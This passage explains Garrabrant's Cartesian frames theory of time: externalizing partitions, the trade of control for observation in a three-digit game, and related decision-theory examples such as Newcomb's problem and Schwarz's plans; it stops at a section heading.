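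In the opposite order, internalizing need not undo externalizing. Start from the company after the budget and internalize the budget again. The agent can choose a budget once more, and the environment now has a demand for each of the two budgets. After we merge duplicate rows, the result is:

| | strong either way | strong if large, weak if small | weak if large, strong if small | weak either way |
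|---|---|---|---|---|
| **high price, large budget** | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| **high price, small budget** | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| **low price, large budget** | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| **low price, small budget** | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The company's original frame had only the two outer columns. The inner columns are spurious unless customers respond to the advertising budget. Externalizing the budget from this larger table gives the same frame as before, because each column of the externalized frame contains one budget and the demand that goes with it, but not what the demand would have been under the other budget. So no operation could recover the original frame from the externalized one alone.

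### The three-digit game

In Garrabrant's main example, Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number together. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe picks the second, and Yosef picks the third, each knowing the digits so far. The world is the finished number. From Yosef's side, the frame after merging duplicates has eight rows and four columns:

| Yosef's first and third digits | Zoe picks 0 | Zoe picks 1 | Zoe copies the first | Zoe negates the first |
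|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0, then 0** | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| **0, then 1** | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| **0, then copy Zoe** | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| **0, then negate Zoe** | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| **1, then 0** | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| **1, then 1** | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| **1, then copy Zoe** | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| **1, then negate Zoe** | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Yosef knows Zoe's digit when he picks the third, but her digit, the second, is not observable in this frame. If a set of worlds is observable, each column must lie entirely inside or entirely outside it. The column in which Zoe copies the first digit contains both 000 and 110, which differ in the second digit.

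Let T₁ be the partition of the eight numbers by their first digit, T₂ the partition by their first two digits, and T₃ the partition into eight single numbers. Externalizing T₁ puts the rows that begin with 0 in one part and the rows that begin with 1 in the other. A choice function picks one of the four rows from each part, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 of them. The new columns are pairs of a first digit and one of Zoe's policies, which makes eight. They merge into four, since once the first digit is given, only the digit that Zoe actually writes matters. Four of the 16 rows are:

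| Yosef's third digit | 00 so far | 01 so far | 10 so far | 11 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **always 0** | 000 | 010 | 100 | 110 |
| **copies the second digit** | 000 | 011 | 100 | 111 |
| **copies the first digit** | 000 | 010 | 101 | 111 |
| **copies the second after 0, is 1 after 1** | 000 | 011 | 101 | 111 |

The 16 rows contain every way the third digit could depend on the first two. For any two rows, some row matches one of them when Zoe writes 0 and the other when she writes 1, so Yosef now observes the second digit.

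Once the environment supplies the first digit, Yosef has less to decide but twice as many options, because each row now needs instructions for both possible first digits. In the original frame, a row that starts with 0 needs no instructions for numbers that start with 1, because choosing that row rules them out. Yosef could have written down those extra instructions anyway. He would then have had 2 × 16 = 32 full policies, but they would have merged in groups of four, as the policies in the two-round game did. He has therefore lost his power over the first digit, and the larger number of rows doesn't mean he has gained any.

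Externalizing T₂ gives the same frame as externalizing T₁. Whatever Zoe's policy is, two rows that agree on the first digit also agree on the second, so the rows fall into the same two parts. Yosef loses no further choices because the second move is Zoe's. Externalizing T₃ puts each of the eight rows in its own part, so there is only one choice function. After merging, the frame has a single row with the eight numbers as its columns.

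| Stage | Rows × columns | Digits he controls | Digits he observes | Controllable sets | Observable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 8 × 4 | first, third | none | 162 | 2 |
| **After the first digit** | 16 × 4 | third | first, second | 16 | 16 |
| **After the second digit** | 16 × 4 | third | first, second | 16 | 16 |
| **After the third digit** | 1 × 8 | none | all three | 0 | 256 |

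The last two columns count sets of numbers, of which there are 2⁸ = 256. For the middle stages, the eight numbers can be grouped into four pairs by their first two digits. Yosef controls a set if it contains exactly one number from each pair, and he observes a set if it contains both or neither from each pair. Each condition is met by 2⁴ = 16 sets. At the start, he can ensure a set if, for at least one first digit, the set contains a number with that first digit whichever second digit Zoe adds. He can prevent a set if he can ensure its complement. He can both ensure and prevent 162 sets.

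Internalizing T₁ after externalizing it restores Yosef's original frame, up to duplicates. Zoe sees the first digit, so the original columns already include every way her digit could depend on it. Internalizing therefore adds no spurious columns, unlike in the company example.

### Observable after a time

Garrabrant uses this construction to define what an agent learns partway through its decisions. Let V and T be partitions of W. V is **observable in C after time T** if V is observable in External^T(C). For example, the second digit is observable to Yosef after T₁ but not at the start, and Black's first move is observable to White after White's first move.

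In the two-round game from earlier, the opponent's opening move was not observable. It becomes observable in the same way when we externalize T, the partition of histories by the result of round one. After we merge duplicates, each of the 16 rows gives the agent's second move for each of the four possible results, and each of the eight columns gives a result of round one and the opponent's second move.

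We can say that Yosef observes Zoe's digit after T₁, even though she has not yet written it at T₁, because the frame covers all the decisions he has left and his only remaining decision comes after hers. If he also had to choose something else before she wrote, her digit would not be observable until that choice had moved into the environment as well.

Yosef also observes the first digit after T₁, so he can take his own earlier choice into account. In reply to a comment, Garrabrant suggests that this may be closer to what philosophers mean by observation. He proposes asking whether an agent observes a set S after we externalize the partition into S and its complement. This condition is weaker than the original definition, which doesn't let agents observe what they control, so it allows a person to read a digit after writing it.

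Some partitions fail even the weaker condition. A reader proposed that every partition becomes observable once we externalize it, and Garrabrant gave the 2 × 2 umbrella table as a counterexample. The agent has no influence on the weather, so externalizing the weather leaves the table unchanged, and the agent still can't observe whether it is raining.

We have to be careful with observations at the end of an agent's decisions, because an agent with one row observes every set by definition. If we externalize the umbrella instead of the weather, the blind agent has one row left, so it observes the rain after choosing its umbrella, even if it never looks outside. The 256 observable sets in the last line of Yosef's table arise in the same way. They show only that he has nothing left to decide, and they would be the same if he had forgotten the whole number.

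### Time as a series of partitions

If worlds are complete histories, each moment gives a partition of W in which two histories are in the same part if they agree on everything up to that moment. A later moment distinguishes more histories, so its partition refines the earlier one, meaning that each of its parts lies inside a part of the earlier partition. Garrabrant therefore represents time as a sequence of partitions T₀, T₁, …, Tₙ, each refining the one before. T₀ has W as its only part, and Tₙ puts every world in its own part.

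Given a frame C whose agent has at least one option, let Cᵢ be External^Tᵢ(C). C₀ is C up to relabelling, and Cₙ has a single row after merging. In the frames between them, the agent has fewer and fewer decisions left to make, and each later agent is a part of the earlier ones.

**Lemma.** If U refines V, then External^U(C) is a multiplicative subagent of External^V(C).

*Proof sketch.* V divides the options of C into parts, and U divides them into finer parts. The earlier agent has to pick one option from each of V's parts. It can do this in two steps. First, a function y picks, for each of V's parts, one of the finer parts inside it. Then a choice function x picks an option from every finer part. For a part b of the coarse division, the agent takes the option x(y(b)), and the resulting world is

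f(x, y, (b, e)) = x(y(b)) · e.

Every choice function for V's parts arises in this way. To get a given q, let y(b) be the finer part that contains q(b), and let x pick q(b) from it. So the earlier agent is equivalent to one who chooses both x and y. The later agent chooses only x, and its environment supplies y along with b and e. It has the same worlds in a different arrangement, as the definition of a multiplicative subagent requires. □

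For Yosef's move from T₀ to T₁, y is his choice of a first digit and x is one of the 16 ways to choose the third. The 32 pairs (x, y) are his full policies from before merging. Applied along the whole series, the lemma gives

Cₙ ◁× … ◁× C₂ ◁× C₁ ◁× C₀.

Garrabrant and colleagues also describe one agent at two times, but they use commitment, which gives an additive subagent. If Yosef commits to starting with 1, his merged table has four rows and two columns, containing only 100, 101, 110 and 111. He observes Zoe's digit in that table as well. The externalized frame keeps all eight numbers, half of them in columns where the first digit is 0. Garrabrant prefers to keep all eight and calls this an updateless view of time, in contrast to the updateful view, which eliminates worlds.

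### Less control, more observation

In Yosef's table, the number of controllable sets never increases from one stage to the next, and the number of observable sets never decreases. Garrabrant proves that, for any frame, every set controllable at one stage was also controllable at all earlier stages, and every set observable at one stage remains observable at all later stages. Suppose again that U refines V.

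**Lemma.** Every set that is controllable in External^U(C) is controllable in External^V(C).

*Proof sketch.* Suppose the later agent can ensure S with a row x. The world then lies in S whatever y, b and e are. The earlier agent chooses both x and y, so it can take the same x with any y at all, and this row also lies inside S. The same argument works for preventing S. An agent that controls S at the later time could therefore have controlled it at the earlier one. □

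**Lemma.** Every set that is observable in External^V(C) is observable in External^U(C).

*Proof sketch.* Let S be observable at the earlier time, and let q₀ and q₁ be two options of the later agent. We want an option q₂ that acts like q₀ when S holds and like q₁ otherwise. We build it one part at a time.

Take one of the finer parts, b, and let b′ be the coarse part that contains it. The earlier agent has an option that picks q₀(b) from b′ and another that picks q₁(b) from b′. It can observe S, so it also has an option that follows the first if S holds and the second if not. Let q₂(b) be what this conditional option picks from b′.

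We still have to check that q₂(b) belongs to b, since the later agent must pick an option from b and not merely from b′. In every environment state, q₂(b) leads to the same world as q₀(b) or the same world as q₁(b). Both of those options belong to b, so their worlds lie in the same part of U. The world that q₂(b) leads to lies in that part as well, which puts q₂(b) in b. Doing this for every finer part gives the conditional option we wanted. □

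Garrabrant compares time to a ritual in which the agent sacrifices control over the world and gains the ability to condition on it. How much the agent loses and gains varies a good deal. Between T₁ and T₂, Yosef neither loses nor gains anything. The lemmas also don't imply that every loss of control brings useful knowledge, and the blind umbrella agent is a counterexample.

The lemmas also hold for series of partitions that don't follow the order of events. Suppose we externalize Yosef's third digit before his first. The two rows where his third digit is always 0 form one part, and the two where it is always 1 form another. Each of the four rows that copy or negate Zoe's digit is its own part, because each makes the third digit depend on Zoe's policy in a different way. There are 2 × 2 = 4 choice functions.

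The resulting agent still decides the first digit if the third is going to be constant, but not otherwise. It therefore controls no set of numbers, and it observes only the third digit. It has less control than the original agent and can observe more, as the lemmas require. We can't identify which series of partitions is the temporal one from this pattern alone.

### Choosing one thing while observing another

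At that point, Garrabrant favoured representing time as a series of partitions, but was not certain that this was the best way. An alternative, in a comment on directions for further work, starts from pairs of partitions (U, V) for which the agent has a subagent that could choose U while observing V. This means the subagent can decide which part of U the world falls into and make that decision depend on V.

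The stages of the three-digit game supply three such pairs:

| Subagent | Could choose | While observing |
|---|---|---|
| **Yosef at the start** | first and third digits | nothing |
| **Yosef after the first digit** | third digit | first and second digits |
| **Yosef after the third digit** | nothing | all three digits |

If a pair qualifies, so does any pair with coarser partitions. An agent who can choose both the first and the third digit can choose the third alone, and an agent who observes two digits observes either one. The informative pairs are those where we can't make one partition finer without making the other coarser. Garrabrant calls these a Pareto frontier (economists use the term for the set of outcomes where improving one thing must worsen another) and thinks it looks a lot like time. As we move along it, the agent gives up choices and gains observations. This is closer to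 Garrabrant's original aim of deriving time from the table, because the moments would emerge from what the agent's parts can do and we wouldn't have to specify them in advance.

The proposal is a sketch. Garrabrant put a question mark after "multiplicative" when describing which subagents to allow, and did not say exactly what "could choose" means. A commenter asked whether each part of U has to be controllable or merely ensurable. The difference seemed to matter because controllable sets are not closed under unions. The sets "the third digit is 0" and "the third digit is 1" are both controllable for Yosef at the start, but their union is W, which he can't prevent.

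The commenter then found that the two readings are almost equivalent. If U has at least two parts and the agent can ensure each of them, it can prevent any one part by ensuring another, so every part is controllable. The readings differ only when U's only part is W. Whether the frontier behaves like time in other ways remains open.

### The prime detector

An agent can become able to observe something it couldn't observe before if we externalize some of its decisions or describe the world more coarsely. Garrabrant found these two changes similar enough that a single definition might cover both. The same commenter argued against this with an example from Garrabrant's post on coarse worlds.

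An AI receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. A world records whether the number is prime, whether the answer is right, and whether the machine is hot or cold. The machine has six strategies, which we can fill in by supposing that it heats up when it works on the number:

| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| **say yes at once** | right, cold | wrong, cold |
| **say no at once** | wrong, cold | right, cold |
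| **compute, then say yes** | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| **compute, then say no** | wrong, hot | right, hot |
| **compute, then answer correctly** | right, hot | right, hot |
| **compute, then answer incorrectly** | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |

Primality is not observable here. To observe it, the machine would need a strategy that acts like "say yes at once" if the number is prime and like "say no at once" if it isn't. That strategy would be right and cold in both columns, but no row has that pair of outcomes. If we leave the temperature out of the worlds, the third and fourth rows become duplicates of the first two. The four distinct rows that remain contain every combination of right and wrong answers, so primality becomes observable. Computing the answer now counts as acting conditionally, because the description no longer includes the computation's effect on the machine.

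The commenter claims that no partition V makes External^V(C) equivalent to this coarser frame. To have both frames over the same set of worlds, the commenter keeps the temperature but changes every "cold" to "hot", which merges the same rows as deleting the temperature would. The resulting frame contains no cold worlds. External^V(C) still contains some, because externalizing rearranges the worlds in the table without removing any. Equivalent frames contain the same worlds, so the two cannot be equivalent for any V.

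The commenter was right to call this only "suggestive of a negative result". The argument proves that externalizing can't produce the coarsened frame, but it would apply to any coarsening that removes worlds from the table, whether or not the agent gains an observation. It doesn't settle whether the machine could come to observe primality after some time, in a frame that still includes the cold worlds.

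In fact it can. Let V have three parts: the cold worlds in which the machine says yes, the cold worlds in which it says no, and all the hot worlds. Externalizing V moves into the environment the decision whether to compute, together with the answer the machine gives if it doesn't. Four options remain, one for each way of answering after computing. In the columns where the machine has stayed cold, all four options give the same world. In the two columns where it has computed, they contain every combination of right and wrong answers. Primality is therefore observable after V, and not only in the empty sense, since the machine still has an answer to choose. (Externalizing only the decision whether to compute is not enough, because the cold machine would still have to choose an answer without having checked the number.)

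The two methods therefore make the same fact observable, but the machine can guarantee a right answer only in the coarse frame. After V, it can guarantee only that its answer is right if it has computed, because the environment may be one in which it answers at once.

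## What kind of agent the series of frames describes

According to *Time in Cartesian Frames*, each frame Cᵢ in the series C₀, C₁, …, Cₙ stands for an agent who persists through time, starting at Tᵢ, rather than a snapshot of the agent at one moment. In the three-digit game, C₀ is Yosef with both of his digits still to choose, and C₁ is Yosef from the moment after he writes the first. If he also had a fifth digit to write, C₁ would include that decision too.

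### The persisting agent and its time-slices

We can also extract a time-slice, the part of the agent that acts only between one moment and the next. In the proof that later agents are parts of earlier ones, the earlier agent chose both x and y, and the later agent chose only x. The time-slice chooses only y, and the agent's later decisions, x, belong to the slice's environment, as another agent's decisions would. Garrabrant calls the slice a "sister" of the later agent, and each of the sisters D₁, …, Dₙ describes the agent over one step.

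Garrabrant and colleagues divide a two-person team in the same way. Player 1's choice narrows the team's behaviour to one part of a partition, and Player 2 chooses a function that settles what happens within each part. Here the slice takes the role of Player 1, and the agent's later self takes the role of Player 2.

Yosef has three slices, with the following sizes after we merge duplicates:

| Slice | Chooses | Rows × columns | Controllable sets | Observable sets |
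|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D₁** | first digit | 2 × 16 | 2 | 2 |
| **D₂** | nothing (Zoe moves) | 1 × 8 | 0 | 256 |
| **D₃** | third digit | 16 × 4 | 16 | 16 |

D₁ has 16 columns because each column specifies which number would result from a 0 and which would result from a 1, with four possibilities for each. At the start, Yosef can make sure the last two digits match by planning to copy Zoe, but the slice D₁ can't, because the third digit is now part of its environment. D₃ is the same as C₂, since Yosef makes no decisions after the third digit.

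Garrabrant considers the persisting agent the more natural notion but gives no detailed argument. The table suggests one possible argument, which is that control never grows and observation never shrinks along the series of persisting agents. The slices control 2, 0 and 16 sets and observe 2, 256 and 16, so their control can grow and their observation can shrink. Also, not every slice is a subagent of the one before it. If the number so far is 00, D₃ can produce either 000 or 001, but no column of D₁ contains two numbers that begin with 0, so D₃ is not a subagent of D₁.

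### Distinguishing worlds or eliminating them

Suppose Yosef writes 1, Zoe writes 0 and Yosef writes 1. On the updateful view of time, each move eliminates worlds. The set of eight numbers shrinks to the four that begin with 1, then to 100 and 101, then to 101 alone. On the updateless view, all eight numbers remain throughout, and each move distinguishes worlds that were previously grouped together, so the partition goes from one part to two, then four, then eight. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it acts on the policy that looked best before it made any observations.

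Before Yosef's last move, the updateful view gives a table with one column, containing the worlds 100 and 101. The updateless view gives C₂, which has 16 rows and four columns. C₂ is the product of four updateful tables, one for each possible pair of first two digits. Each of these tables has two choices, and each row of C₂ combines one choice from each table, which gives 2⁴ = 16 rows.

### Observation by product and by tensor

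Garrabrant defines observation in both ways and proves that the definitions agree. Let C be a frame with at least one option, and let S₁, …, Sₙ be the parts of a finite partition of W. The agent observes the partition if either of these equivalent conditions holds:

- **By product:** C ≃ C₁ & … & Cₙ, where every world in the table of Cᵢ belongs to Sᵢ.
- **By tensor:** C ≃ C₁ ⊗ … ⊗ Cₙ, where the agent of Cᵢ is powerless outside Sᵢ.

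An agent is powerless outside S if, whenever a₀ · e lies outside S, every other option a₁ gives the same world (a₁ · e = a₀ · e). Its choice therefore makes a difference only in columns that lie entirely inside S.

The frames Assume^Sᵢ(C) from the last section satisfy the product condition. For the tensor condition, let Rᵢ be the set of worlds in C's table that lie outside Sᵢ, and take Cᵢ to be Assume^Sᵢ(C) & 1_Rᵢ. Here 1_R is the frame with a single option and one column for each world in R (see *Cartesian Frames Definitions*). Including 1_Rᵢ adds the missing worlds to the table but gives the agent no influence over them.

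For the agent who sees the weather before choosing an umbrella, the two members of the tensor are a rainy-day self and a sunny-day self:

| Rainy-day self | rain | sun, umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| **carry if it rains** | ur | us | ns |
| **don't carry if it rains** | nr | us | ns |

| Sunny-day self | sun | rain, umbrella | rain, no umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| **carry if it is sunny** | us | ur | nr |
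| **don't carry if it is sunny** | ns | ur | nr |

Together, the rainy-day self and the sunny-day self have four pairs of options, which are the agent's four policies. A column of the tensor must fit both tables. If it rains, the rainy-day self determines whether the world is ur or nr, and the sunny-day self has no influence. If it is sunny, the sunny-day self determines the world, and the rainy-day self has no influence. No other column fits, so the tensor is the familiar table with four rows and two columns.

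In the product, the rainy-day self can assume that it will rain, while in the tensor it can assume only that its choice won't matter if it doesn't rain. The members of the tensor are multiplicative subagents of C, but the members of the product usually aren't subagents. The frame of an agent who can assume rain has no column matching C's column for sun, so there isn't even a morphism from that frame to C.

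Garrabrant prefers the tensor, although it is more complicated, because he expects it to handle approximate observation better. Suppose planning to carry an umbrella in the rain means keeping one in the hall, where it is slightly in the way on sunny days. If the worlds include this detail, the agent can no longer observe rain exactly, because its plan for rain also affects the sunny worlds. We can still describe a rainy-day self with a small effect on sunny worlds, whereas a self for whom sunny worlds don't exist can have no effect on them. This advantage is informal so far, because a frame has no measure of distance between worlds and so doesn't define a "small" effect.

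### A test on forgetting

Garrabrant does not discuss memory in *Time in Cartesian Frames*, so the following test is not his. Suppose Yosef forgets his first digit as soon as he writes it and never sees Zoe's digit. He has four policies, one for each pair of first and third digits. Zoe still sees his first digit, so the table has the same four columns as before.

Now externalize the first digit. The options fall into two parts with two options each, so there are four choice functions:

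| Yosef's third digit | 00 so far | 01 so far | 10 so far | 11 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **always 0** | 000 | 010 | 100 | 110 |
| **always 1** | 001 | 011 | 101 | 111 |
| **copies the first digit** | 000 | 010 | 101 | 111 |
| **negates the first digit** | 001 | 011 | 100 | 110 |

Zoe's digit is not observable in this table, which is correct because Yosef never sees it. But Yosef's first digit is observable, even though he has forgotten it. At his last move, the real Yosef can only write 0 or 1, and he can't copy a digit he doesn't remember. The table has two extra rows because a choice function picks the third digit separately for each first digit.

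Even before we externalize anything, the table doesn't show whether Yosef remembers his first digit. If he does, he can make the third digit depend on it, which gives eight full policies. But each policy also fixes the first digit, so it uses only one of its two instructions for the third. The policies therefore merge in pairs, leaving the same table we would get if he forgot, and no operation on that table can distinguish the two cases.

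The two cases differ if chance decides the first digit. Suppose Yosef may also toss a coin and write its result, or the opposite, and the coin belongs to the environment. If he remembers what he wrote, he has a policy of repeating it at the end. If he forgets both the coin and the digit, he has no such policy. Externalizing the first digit doesn't give him one, because in the columns where he followed the coin, his third digit is the same for either result. His first digit is therefore observable after T₁ only if he remembers it. So frames can represent memory of what a policy leaves open, but not memory of moves that the policy settles.

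### Beliefs, goals and a rule for choosing

Like all Cartesian frames, those in the series contain no beliefs, probabilities or goals, and no rule for picking a row. Garrabrant suggests adding an account of what agents should do. Garrabrant and colleagues expect utilities to be fairly easy to add, since the worlds of a frame can already be numbers. They leave open how a probability measure over environment states would interact with the rest of the theory.

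A commenter on *Time in Cartesian Frames* hopes frames could also help distinguish goals about the world from goals about an agent's own inputs. Someone whose only goal is to feel happy might accept a permanent illusion, while someone who wants to achieve something would not. The difference seems to depend on where the boundary between agent and environment lies, but the commenter is unsure whether frames can express this difference.

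Garrabrant and colleagues use Newcomb's problem as an example of a decision matrix, and it also illustrates why probabilities are hard to add. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-box") or both boxes ("two-box").

| | opaque box full | opaque box empty |
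|---|---|---|
| **one-box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **two-box** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let u(w) be the utility of a world w. Causal decision theory weights the columns by probabilities that don't depend on the act, provided that the act has no causal influence on them. Evidential decision theory treats the act as evidence about the column:

- causal value of a = Σₑ P(e) u(a · e)
- evidential value of a = Σₑ P(e | a) u(a · e)

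If utility is money, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing under the causal rule, whatever the probabilities are. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 under the evidential rule and two-boxing is worth $11,000.

We could also label the columns "prediction right" and "prediction wrong". The same four amounts then appear in a different arrangement:

| | prediction right | prediction wrong |
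|---|---|---|
| **one-box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **two-box** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the first column has a probability of 99% for both acts, one-boxing now scores higher under the first formula. A causal decision theorist would reject these columns, because the act affects whether the prediction is right. But the triple (A, E, ·) contains no information about causes, so a modeller who adds probabilities to a frame has to add the causal information too.

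### Two evidential rules and one causal rule

Decisions in sequence raise a further question about what counts as "the act". Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study an agent who alternates between acting and observing for a fixed number of steps. A hidden state may influence both what the agent does and what it observes. Let h be the history so far, a the next act, o the next observation and π the agent's policy from now on. They compare three rules, which differ in the probability they assign to o:

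| Rule | Probability of o |
|---|---|
| **Action-evidential** | P(o \| h, a) |
| **Policy-evidential** | P(o \| h, π) |
| **Causal** | P(o \| h, do(a)) |

The symbol do(a) means that we set the act to a from outside and ignore whatever would normally have caused it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a fourth rule, defined with do(π), would give the same probabilities as do(a). Acts set from outside provide no evidence about the hidden state, and later acts can't influence an earlier observation.

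The two evidential rules lead to different choices in an example about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Petting the kitten is pleasant but is evidence of infection, so both evidential agents would refuse to pet it. The policy-evidential agent counts this planned refusal as evidence of good health from the start, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't count the refusal until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. The causal agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten.

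This difference roughly matches the one between a persisting agent and a time-slice. The persisting agent's option covers all the decisions still to come, as π does, while the slice's option covers only the next step, as a does. The match is inexact because Everitt and colleagues' agent takes the history h as given, whereas an updateless frame also keeps the other histories. But anyone who adds evidential beliefs to a series of frames has to decide whether the evidence is the slice's choice or the persisting agent's.

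### Plans that the agent would not carry out

Representing a policy as a row of a frame also assumes that the agent will follow it to the end. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that an agent can rationally choose a plan that it can't rationally carry out, even if nothing unexpected happens along the way.

His main example changes Newcomb's problem. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. The agent can one-box, two-box or let a coin decide. The predictor foresees the agent's choice but not the coin's result. Before opening the box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. The plans have these values in dollars, with averages for the coin:

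| Plan | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| **one-box, bet "right"** | 125 | −75 |
| **one-box, bet "wrong"** | 75 | 75 |
| **two-box, bet "right"** | 25 | 25 |
| **two-box, bet "wrong"** | 175 | −25 |
| **coin, bet "right"** | 75 | −25 |
| **coin, bet "wrong"** | 125 | 25 |

The version of causal decision theory that Schwarz examines here permits an option only if it is best assuming the agent chooses it. If several options meet this condition, the agent must take the most valuable one. An agent who is sure to one-box would do better to two-box and bet "wrong", for $175. An agent who is sure to two-box would do better to one-box and bet "wrong", for $75. Only tossing the coin and betting "wrong" meets the condition. It makes the two columns equally likely, so it is worth $75 on average, and no other plan is then worth more.

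An agent who decides one step at a time should arguably one-box and then bet "right", which guarantees $125. Two-boxing is no longer tempting, because the agent expects to bet "right" whatever it does now, and would lose that bet if it had two-boxed. The agent does better when it can't settle both steps at once, because a predictor who expects one-boxing fills the box.

Schwarz's second example involves two buttons. If the predictor expects the agent to press only the first, pressing neither pays $15 and anything else pays $12. After any other prediction, pressing both pays $10 and anything else pays nothing. The plan to press only the first button fails the test, because pressing neither would then pay more. Only the plan to press both passes. But once the agent has pressed the first button, it can no longer press neither, so stopping there now passes the test too, and it pays $12 instead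 of the $10 for pressing both.

In terms of frames, pressing the first button is a commitment that deletes two rows. The entries in the remaining rows stay the same, but the agent's reasons for choosing among them change. Schwarz also considers a more permissive causal theory, which allows any option that passes the test and lets the agent carry out the original plan in both examples. Whether a row describes something the agent would do can therefore depend on the decision rule, which a frame does not include.

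### Free choice in a deterministic world

Garrabrant and colleagues assume that an agent chooses freely among its rows, and they relate this assumption to Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that the agent can make true if he pleases. A reader of Garrabrant's first post asked how an agent can have this freedom if prior causes determine everything. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature allow only one history, so Yosef will write one particular number, and the other rows of his table seem to list things that could never have happened.

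Rohin Shah accepts part of this objection in his account of the theory. He says we can't apply frames directly to deterministic physical laws, and that they describe what agency looks like from the inside. While Yosef is deciding, he doesn't know which digit he will write, and he has to consider both. Everitt and colleagues impose a similar requirement. Their agent follows a deterministic policy, but its model of the world must give every act a positive probability, because otherwise it couldn't consider what would follow from an act it never takes.

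The reply explains why a deliberating agent needs more than one row, but not which things deliberate. Shah constructs a frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight and the ice sheets either melt or don't. This frame satisfies every condition in the definition, but he stresses that we shouldn't model the atmosphere as an agent.

The inside view also fits the start of the series better than it fits the later frames. Once Yosef has written 1 and remembers it, numbers that begin with 0 are no longer possible from his viewpoint, so the updateful table leaves them out. C₁ keeps them because it describes his remaining decisions from his viewpoint at the start, before he wrote anything.

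## Limits on placing frames inside frames

The worlds in Yosef's table are three-digit numbers, which include what he writes but not the thinking behind it. A real Yosef, though, thinks in the same world in which he writes. Someone who asks for a frame inside a frame may want a world that contains the agent's own reasoning. They may want something simpler, a frame over another agent's options, like Alice's place in the team. That construction, D°(Z), always works, because any set can serve as the worlds of a frame. Or they may want a frame whose worlds are themselves whole frames, which works only within limits of size.

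### Whole frames as worlds

No finite W with two or more worlds can contain a distinct world for each two-by-two frame over W. Such a frame is a table with four cells, each containing a world, so n worlds give n⁴ tables, which is more than n whenever n is at least 2. For example, two worlds give 2⁴ = 16 tables. If we expand W to 16 worlds to include them, there are then 16⁴ = 65,536 tables.

Merging equivalent frames doesn't help. The 16 tables over x and y reduce to seven:

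| After deleting duplicates | Number of the 16 tables |
|---|---|
| x alone | 1 |
| y alone | 1 |
| one row containing x and y | 2 |
| one column containing x and y | 2 |
| x on one diagonal, y on the other | 2 |
| three cells with x, one with y | 4 |
| three cells with y, one with x | 4 |

A finite W with n worlds has too few worlds to represent every frame over W by a different world. The frames with the same world in every cell already require all n, which leaves none for a frame with a row containing two different worlds.

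If W is infinite, each finite frame can be represented by a different world in W. With the worlds numbered w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, a table with m rows and n columns gets the number 2^m × 3^n × 5^i × 7^j × …, where each cell has its own prime, starting from 5, and the exponent is the number of the world in that cell. For example, the table with rows (w₀, w₁) and (w₁, w₁) gets the number 2² × 3² × 5⁰ × 7 × 11 × 13 = 36,036. Different tables get different numbers because a number has only one factorisation into primes, so w₃₆₀₃₆ can stand for this table and no other.

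But this only gives the table a name, because the evaluation function just returns w₃₆₀₃₆. If the agent is then to choose a row of that table, we need a second evaluation, which brings us back to the construction for successive decisions. The size obstacle applies only when a single set W has to contain the frames over itself, and in that construction the snapshots and the histories can be different sets. With two histories, for example, we can use all 16 tables as snapshots.

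### Checking the theory by machine

A reader raised the question of size in a comment under *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, asking whether the theory would lose much if it allowed only finite frames. The reader was formalising the sequence's results in higher-order logic (HOL), a language for proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof.

The formalisation had to treat the collection of all frames over W as a set that contains C ⊸ D whenever it contains C and D. The options of C ⊸ D are the morphisms from C to D. Suppose C has infinitely many rows and columns and the same world in every cell. Every pair of functions then satisfies the adjointness condition, so C ⊸ C has more options than C, in the same sense that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Applying ⊸ again gives a still larger frame. When all the sets in C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) are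 finite, there are at most |B|^|A| × |E|^|F| morphisms from C to D, so C ⊸ D is finite too.

The commenter added that some restriction is necessary even outside HOL. Suppose a set K contained every frame over W. For any subset s of K, there is a frame over W whose options are the members of s. The commenter noted that "the environment and evaluation function are unimportant", so we can leave the environment empty. This frame would have to be in K, and different subsets give different frames, so K would have at least as many members as subsets, which contradicts Cantor's theorem.

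These frames differ only in their row labels, which biextensional equivalence ignores, so the argument must change before it applies to frames as worlds. For each subset S of W, take the one-row frame 1_S, in which the agent is powerless and the entries are the worlds in S. Equivalent frames contain the same worlds, so no two of these frames are equivalent. By Cantor's theorem again, even an infinite W has fewer worlds than subsets, so it can't include a distinct world for each frame of a powerless agent.

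The commenter suspected that the operations of the sequence might be enough to produce a similar contradiction, but had not found one. Ordinary set theory rules this out for the sum, the tensor and ⊸. One can start with any set of frames over W, add the result of each operation on each pair, and repeat. Each stage is a set, so their union is also a set. Any two frames in the union appear together at some stage, and the next stage contains their combination. This construction can fail in HOL because every element must belong to a type of fixed size, which the later stages can outgrow.

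Garrabrant replied that he had mostly imagined finite cases and didn't think the restriction would lose much. The definition of a frame doesn't include this restriction. The commenter's project was still in progress and listed no finished proofs. Another reader encoded an example in Avalog, an experimental theorem prover, and called the result very basic. A completed formalisation would establish that the theorems follow from the definitions, but not whether a row of a table is a good model of a choice.

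### A proof of one's own action

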